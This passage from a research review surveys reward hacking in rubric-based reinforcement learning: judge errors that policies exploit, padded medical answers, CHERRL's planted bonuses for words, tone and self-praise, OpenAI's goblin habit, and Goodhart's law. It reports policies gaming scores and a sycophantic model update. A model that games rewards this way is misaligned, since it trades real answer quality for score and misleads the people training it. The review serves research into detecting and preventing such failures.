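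With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using larger policies didn't reduce exploitation under the weak judge. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

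The rate is a share of all new credit, so it can rise partly because genuine improvements run out. But under the weak judge, the answers also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, where the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 undeserved credits by the type of mistake:

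- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them. An example would be a criterion that asks for rest and a date for a check-up, which the judge passes for rest alone.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or a claim without the reason that the criterion demanded.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact point.

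The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one. The types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to leave fewer errors to exploit, but of the same types.

### Knowing when to stop

The training reward gives no warning of this decline, because it keeps rising to the end. Asking three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint would give one, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sample answers $y$, and compare how likely the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric $C$ in view:

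$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap $\Delta$, called the self-internalization gap, is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. At $\Delta = -0.5$, a typical token is about 61% as likely without the rubric as with it.

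Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other in all four main runs. Under the weak judge, the gap levelled off or reversed midway, when the policy had stopped improving.

The gap is useful only if the policy writes good answers when given the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model already did, with a panel score of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. But the benefit of stopping training on time was small. Across three model sizes, picking the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% of the best panel score, while picking by the gap lost at most 0.13%. The policy had already learned most of its bad behaviors by the stopping point.

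### Faults that the rubric does not mention

Training with a strong judge did not make the model better overall. After a model was trained on medical rubrics with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a panel of models grading with the rubric preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
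|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they require. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify correctness, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

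Answers nearly tripled in length and made more factual claims, including more false ones. For a given prompt, however, meeting more of the "contains" criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false. This suggests that errors increased mostly because the answers made more claims.

HealthBench's own criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and prohibitions. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 below the untrained model's. That fits the explanation, but the prompts also differ. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training on rebalanced rubrics.

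### Separating the two explanations

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to faults the rubric doesn't mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the rubric points, which lets a policy that misses the main decision make up the lost points with easy ones. The second paper tested its explanation by changing one part of the training at a time. Each row below is the average of three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, except the row for the untrained model.

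| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria count three times | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| One criterion on appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
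| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Making answers 42% shorter barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The only run with answers close to the untrained model's in length also kept most of the original appropriateness. That run used a strong KL penalty, which also prevented most of the gain in coverage.

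Grouping the criteria, which the next part explains, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7. Every version used the same criteria with the same wording, so missing criteria can't explain these differences. GPT-5.6-luna also scored the grouped version higher than the weighted sum, at 22.4 against 14.4.

But the result with the added criterion supports the other explanation. This version keeps the sum and adds one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. The comparison somewhat favors the added criterion, since it covers nearly the same thing as the test. In a sample of the training judge's "not met" verdicts on this criterion, about half or more were also wrong.

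Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help at all. If the policy had mainly been skipping the important decision because it brought too little reward, the extra weight should have had some effect. Perhaps the answers often included the decision but buried it. An answer that mentions 911 only after 2,165 characters still meets a criterion that requires an emergency referral, and no criterion penalizes the text before it.

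Both explanations are probably partly right. Adding the criterion and grouping the checklist in the paper's preferred way together brought appropriateness to 43.1, better than either change alone.

Doubao-mini was the training judge in every run, so the controls can't show how much a better judge would have helped. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the strong judge cut the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Grouping changes both the arithmetic and the judge's task, because the judge has to assess several criteria together and may detect problems that it would miss when assessing them one at a time.

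### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a fix called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and otherwise earns nothing for that group.

Suppose a group contains two criteria worth 5 points each: an emergency referral, which the policy gets right 20% of the time, and a reminder to drink water, which it includes 50% of the time. Under a sum, always including the reminder would add 2.5 points on average. Under grouping, if the two are independent, the expected reward is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 point, and always including the reminder adds only 1 more. Always getting the referral right adds 4 points under either rule, so under grouping it adds four times as much as always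 including the reminder.

The language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the whole group fails. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns the rubric's 32 criteria into four groups. The group for recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

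In the editing test, naming an item added 7.3 points under the sum. Grouping the original wording removed this gain (−0.3), and ProRubric reduced it to 2.2. Under ProRubric, recommending an unneeded test lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2.

After training, the ProRubric model scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Both scores are higher than the weighted sum's, but appropriateness is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. The ProRubric model answered the message about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. The group scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for a failed group with the others. In the car accident example, the emergency group is worth 59 of 233 points, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the maximum. The model's answers also remained long, averaging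 9,800 characters.

The strict all-or-nothing rule may not matter much. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and removing most failure clauses lowered the score only to 34.5, a drop close to the variation between runs. In medicine, the single overall score did as well as ProRubric without anyone rewriting the rubric. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

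Two other results from the paper are more encouraging. ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 kept appropriateness at 48.0 and still raised coverage to 30.5, with answers of 4,900 characters. A model that only imitated RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Picking the best of six optimizes much less strongly for the same type of score than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The imitation model's results fell on other measures, including by 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

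### Changing the criteria at every step

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, keeps the summed score but makes it less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. It drops the same criteria for every answer to that prompt, so GRPO can still compare the answers. The method adds one line of code and no calls to the judge.

Ignoring a fraction $f$ of the criteria shrinks one answer's lead over another by that fraction on average, and GRPO's rescaling cancels this. But it also makes the lead noisier, especially when the lead comes from few criteria. If an answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, dropping half the criteria at random leaves an average lead of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the same lead comes from four criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is 1. Leads from a single criterion therefore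 give a less reliable signal than leads from broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it is the cause.

Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. When no rubric criteria were dropped, the gold score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and averaged 28.2 between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score averaged 30.1 over those later steps. The improvement was larger on science questions, from 50.4 to 57.4. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

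Dropout hardly improved the best checkpoint, which reached 31.5. The method mainly slows the decline after the peak, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from it. But finding the peak required a gold judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Nearly all these results come from a single run per setting, and all of them use a weak training judge.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time and still rewards the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold score by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at the largest model size.

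### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric also checks the location.

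Over nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained with these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that correct for length or style. None of these tests was medical. The repaired criteria are still averaged with equal weight, and RubricArmor counts an attack only if the bad answer earns full marks. A policy could therefore score 0.9 with a bad answer that fails one crucial criterion and meets nine easy ones, and RubricArmor would not count it as an attack.

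A yes-or-no criterion gives zero both to an answer that omits a fact and to one that gets it wrong. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by having the judge mark each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). With a criterion on the legal deadline, this would penalise the false date in answer B. In the paper's medical training runs, this scoring raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4 and the average over six medical benchmarks from 49.3 to 51.5. However, correct statements can still offset errors. An answer with two correct points and one wrong one gets the same average as an answer with one correct point and two omissions.

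### Writing, dialogue and science

Training on a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for four subjects and asked two judges, who were given no rubric, to choose between the trained and untrained models' answers. The table shows how often the *untrained* model won when a judge made a consistent choice. The last column shows the change in appropriateness, measured here with four criteria that apply to any subject, such as addressing the main request first and including only material that helps.

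| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. In science, they disagreed almost completely. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently counted the extra material in their favor.

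The editing test explains part of this pattern. Naming an item without discussing it added 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no detectable effect in writing or science. Science criteria tend to require work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so naming the item isn't enough to satisfy them. In all four subjects, though, the reward also rose when an answer included correct but unrequested material. The paper does not establish why this didn't hurt the writing models, but suggests that they may work the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

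Some questions require broad coverage. On ResearchQA, which asks for surveys of research topics, the weighted-sum model scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1, because ProRubric's answers sometimes left out niche methods that the weighted-sum model listed.

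## A bonus for particular words in the laboratory and in ChatGPT

The medical experiments could only partly separate a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric and from the way the points add up, because all three affected the same reward. The cause is easier to see when researchers add one known flaw to an ordinary reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHERRL, a training environment that does this. In the same year, OpenAI traced a flaw it had introduced unknowingly, a reward that favoured answers mentioning goblins.

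### A known bonus on a clean score

The reward in CHERRL is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the score from 0 to 1 that an ordinary LLM judge gives an answer for meeting its rubric. A second judge checks only for one target feature, and $b$ is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers record the two parts separately.

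A bonus of 0.5 is large enough to outweigh a factual error. Suppose the clean judge scores a correct answer about the deposit at 0.8 and an answer with a false deadline at 0.4. If only the second answer contains the rewarded word, the bonus raises its score to 0.9 and it wins. The second judge is a language model, but its bonus works like a term in a heuristic judge, since it adds a fixed number of points for a feature that has little to do with quality.

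Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model served as both judges. They rewarded four features, one per run:

- Words: forms of "empower" on VerInstruct, and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone: blessings and polite, reassuring closing remarks.
- Format: a fixed structure in three parts.
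- Self-praise: a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

### Dating the onset

To say when hacking starts, the researchers combine two measures. The first is the reward gap $G(t)$, the average difference between the biased and the clean score at training step $t$. The two scores differ only by the bonus, so

$$G(t) = \alpha \times \text{share of answers that earn the bonus}$$

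With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers earn the bonus. The second measure is the share of high-scoring answers (those with a total of at least 0.99) that show the feature, as detected by a separate set of text patterns. This share can rise early because an answer with the bonus counts as high-scoring at a clean score of only 0.49, rather than 0.99.

The researchers smooth both measures over five steps and look for the first step at which each reaches its threshold. They use three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which makes 12 combinations. They take the most common resulting step as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

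| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

Neither measure depends on whether the clean score falls, so the onset marks when the feature spreads, not when quality starts to decline. In the runs that rewarded words or self-praise, the clean score levelled off or fell after the onset while the biased score kept rising. The clean judge is itself a model, and when two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

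### Why some bonuses take longer to find

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often a feature already accompanies good answers. They count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5, and calculate an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers}}$$

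Suppose one in ten successful answers contains self-praise (odds of 1 to 9) and two in eleven unsuccessful answers do (odds of 2 to 9), so the odds ratio is 0.5. A feature with a ratio above 1 becomes more common in ordinary training, because the clean score already favours many of the answers that contain it. A feature with a low ratio has to spread despite the clean score. Within each dataset, the order of the onsets in the table exactly matches the order of the odds ratios.

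However, the pattern rests on only six runs, and the paper's further runs weaken it. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0, and write that the relationship held throughout. But at $\alpha = 0.3$, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), and its onset came 183 steps later. The same reversal appeared at $\alpha = 1.0$. The two settings use different datasets, which may explain the exception, but the odds ratio alone isn't enough to predict an onset.

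The feature's frequency also matters. In two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, no hacking appeared, and the biased and clean scores stayed close. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced these features. People rarely end an instruction-following task with a blessing or answer a medical question in a rigid three-part form. As with bold type in offline DPO, training has little to reinforce when the policy rarely writes the feature. The policy might still have learned to exploit the bonus in a longer run, so these two results don't show that the judge's flaw was harmless.

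After the onset, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one for format. To find out why format spread more slowly, the researchers asked the untrained model 300 times to produce each feature. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for words, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. They conclude that a feature spreads more slowly if it is hard for the model to produce.

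A larger bonus didn't make format spread faster. Going from 20% to 30% of answers took about 140 steps at all three values of $\alpha$. For words on HealthBench, a larger bonus did bring the onset forward, from step 133 at $\alpha = 0.3$ to step 70 at $\alpha = 1.0$. The conclusion about difficulty is based on only one hard feature, format, which might also have spread slowly because a three-part structure conflicts with what many of the tasks require.

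### What the bonuses cost

The researchers also trained a model on each dataset with the clean score alone, to separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of training.

| Reward | Trained on VerInstruct, tested on IFBench | Trained and tested on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | no hacking |
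| Bonus for tone | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three bonuses on VerInstruct left the model worse at following instructions than before training. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and tone removed much of the model's improvement, and the bonus for self-praise left it well below its starting point. Self-praise spread last on both datasets and did the most damage. Its low odds ratio may explain both the delay and the damage, since a reward for a feature found mostly in bad answers takes effect slowly and pushes the policy towards those answers.

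A general benchmark could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, and the model trained on the clean score alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward some of the same features.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Outside CHERRL, a developer sees only the total score. The researchers therefore built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of the shortcut without access to the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it appears at different steps, and narrows the search to the steps where it becomes common.

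In the six runs with hacking, the agent's estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, and they fell inside the range or within six steps of it. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average when it used the same underlying model and by 46 when it used Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, found nothing in any of the HealthBench runs. The specialised agent cost about five cents per run.

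The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. When particular words earned a bonus on HealthBench, the agent reported that the answers were getting longer, although it cited "feel free" as evidence. A developer who acted on that report might have added a length penalty and left the bonus in place. The test excluded the two runs without hacking, so it did not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

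### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI had no clean score to compare against when ChatGPT began to overuse particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar, and OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. The count included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few uses and asked for the words to be added. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

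The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT was "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, described a playful mentor who avoids taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

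The prompt calls for playful language, which explains some of this. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

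OpenAI does not say whether this reward was a written rule or a model, and either could have had this effect. For example, a rule that counted metaphors would favour goblins without containing the word "goblin", and so would an LLM judge told to reward playfulness.

### From one personality to the others

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when OpenAI tracked the two words during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though it started much lower without it.

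Reused training data could then strengthen the habit. Developers often collect answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. If the reward has made goblins more common in the answers, some of these examples will mention them. The next model then learns to mention goblins before its own reinforcement learning begins, so more of its answers earn the reward, and the next set of examples mentions goblins more often. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

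OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which lowered the number of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses. It also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. These last two steps came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention these or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

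### What the experiment and the incident can each establish

The cause is certain in CHERRL because the researchers chose the bonus, trained a comparison model without it, and could see how much it added to each answer's score. OpenAI reports no such comparison, so its explanation is an inference, though a good one. The audit shows that answers with goblins tended to score higher, but those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. Deleting only the goblin from an answer and scoring it again, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type, would have shown whether the goblin itself raised the score. The parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt could have come partly from some other reward that also favoured creatures.

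The ChatGPT incident provides kinds of evidence that CHERRL cannot. Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward goblins, and the bias was probably much weaker than half the scale, yet it still changed a product with a very large number of users. The habit also lasted through several models. CHERRL can't show a habit spreading to other conditions or passing to later models, because it applies its bonus to every prompt in a single training run.

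One incident is weak evidence of how common such habits are. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. It also mentions a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to validate users. OpenAI's standard evaluations missed that change as well, and the company had to withdraw the update.

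### Why a habit spreads

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula to describe this. For small steps on $N$ prompts,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \operatorname{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

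The left side is the relative rate at which answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes more likely. The reward is $r$, and $K$ measures how much a step that makes answer $y'$ more likely for prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely for $x$. If each prompt had its own weights, $K$ would be zero between different prompts, and training on one prompt would not change the answers to another.

In the goblin case, let $y$ be an answer with a goblin to a prompt $x$ without the Nerdy personality. Under Nerdy prompts, answers with goblins get higher rewards, and they probably also have a larger $K$, because the network partly relies on the same weights to write the word in either case. The covariance is then positive, which makes $y$ more likely. Under all other prompts, the reward neither favours nor penalises goblins, so those terms are close to zero and don't offset the increase. The formula gives a relative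 rate, so if $K$ is similar with and without the Nerdy prompt, mentions should grow by a similar proportion in both, as OpenAI observed.

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows what happens when an answer rewarded on one prompt is penalised on others. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication questions with a flawed scoring program that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the program accepted a given wrong answer for only one question, it penalised that answer on the other 63, and the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When each question had its own weights, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

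Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in small open models. They had Qwen3-4B answer thousands of ordinary questions with a goblin in every answer, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers under various system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model later mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and in 39% under others. The habit tended to spread less when the training prompt put the network in an internal state further from its usual one.

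Training a model to mention goblins under one prompt affected its answers elsewhere much more if it had already been trained on goblins. In a fresh model, averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. If the model had first gone through goblin training without a system prompt, the figure elsewhere was 68.0% after the second round. The first round alone produced 46.4%, so the second added about 22 points, compared with almost nothing in a fresh model. This loosely resembles OpenAI's loop, in which GPT-5.5 learned from goblin examples before its reinforcement learning, but Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples and put a goblin in every one.

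Filtering the examples, as OpenAI did, removes the words but may not remove everything that goes with them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that a model can pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers the other model wrote, even after filtering. In their own experiment, a policy wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a planted preference for one animal scored them. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the policy's preferences shifted slightly but measurably towards that animal. These shifts disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals.

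Developers may want a habit to spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues test whether good behaviour that OpenAI rewards in some realistic situations carries over to others.

For unwanted habits, Zhao and colleagues propose a penalty on changes outside the training prompt. The usual KL penalty compares the policy with its reference on the prompts used in training, so if those all contain the Nerdy prompt, it doesn't directly measure what happens without it. Their version makes the comparison under the default prompt $s_0$, which has no added instructions:

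$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

For the model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut the frequency of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while their frequency under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Mixing in the original model's answers to ordinary prompts worked about as well. In both cases, the starting model did not overuse goblins. If the starting model already mentions them too often, as one trained on reused examples might, the penalty will preserve that overuse too.

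## Goodhart's law and the measurement of over-optimisation

In most of the experiments so far, training raised a score while the quality it was meant to measure rose more slowly, stalled or fell. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, but developers can't use the saying to predict when the decline will start or how large it will be. Researchers have since classified these failures, formally defined reward hacking, and measured how quality changes with more optimisation against a proxy score.

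### A remark about money

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation, had been the most stable. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that central banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In his words, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

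*Goodhart's law (2018)*, a repost of Goodhart's own account, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording came later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, citing Keith Hoskin, wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart also mentions a problem this wording leaves out, which is that authorities who set a target want to show that they met it, so they may overlook signs of manipulation. A developer who tests a model with a judge much like the training judge can make the same mistake without meaning to.

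### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy. These mechanisms often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose two answers about the deposit are equally good, but one says *inventory* and the other says *check-in list*. A keyword rule scores the first higher only because its wording matches. If noise and quality vary equally, only half of a high-scoring answer's lead is real on average, but that answer is still expected to be better. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount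 a high score. The discount corrects the developer's expectations, but if every score has the same amount of noise, the ranking doesn't change and the judge picks the same answers.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. If all the answers in a dataset have between 50 and 200 words, the longer ones may well be better, and a judge could reasonably add points for each word. The same judge would also score a 2,000-word answer above a 200-word one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the judge is a simplification that was adequate for ordinary answers, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends further out. In the other, the relationship itself changes at a boundary. For example, extra words may help until an online form cuts the answer off.

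Causal Goodhart is the mistake of treating a sign of quality as a cause of it. For example, careful writers may both use headings and check their facts, so answers with headings are more often correct. But learning to add headings does not make a policy's answers more correct. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who edits students' grades to raise them.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. A job applicant who knows that a program screens applications for keywords can paste in the whole advertisement. Cutting off losing answers to exploit AlpacaEval's length correction is another example. It is less clear whether a policy in training fits this category. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where a regulator offers an incentive and people respond only to that incentive, as in the story of colonial officials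 who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras. Reinforcement learning looks much like this, except that an ordinary policy has no plan and writes more of whatever earned a reward.

### When two rankings disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), asks when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average proxy score and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

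$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score but lower the true reward. The deposit rule is hackable because it scores a policy that always gives answer B above one that always gives C, while a lawyer would rank them the other way round. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and training that raises the score cannot lower the true reward.

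A proxy that leaves out part of the true reward may or may not be hackable, depending on what it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one cleaning plan strictly above another that the owner strictly prefers.

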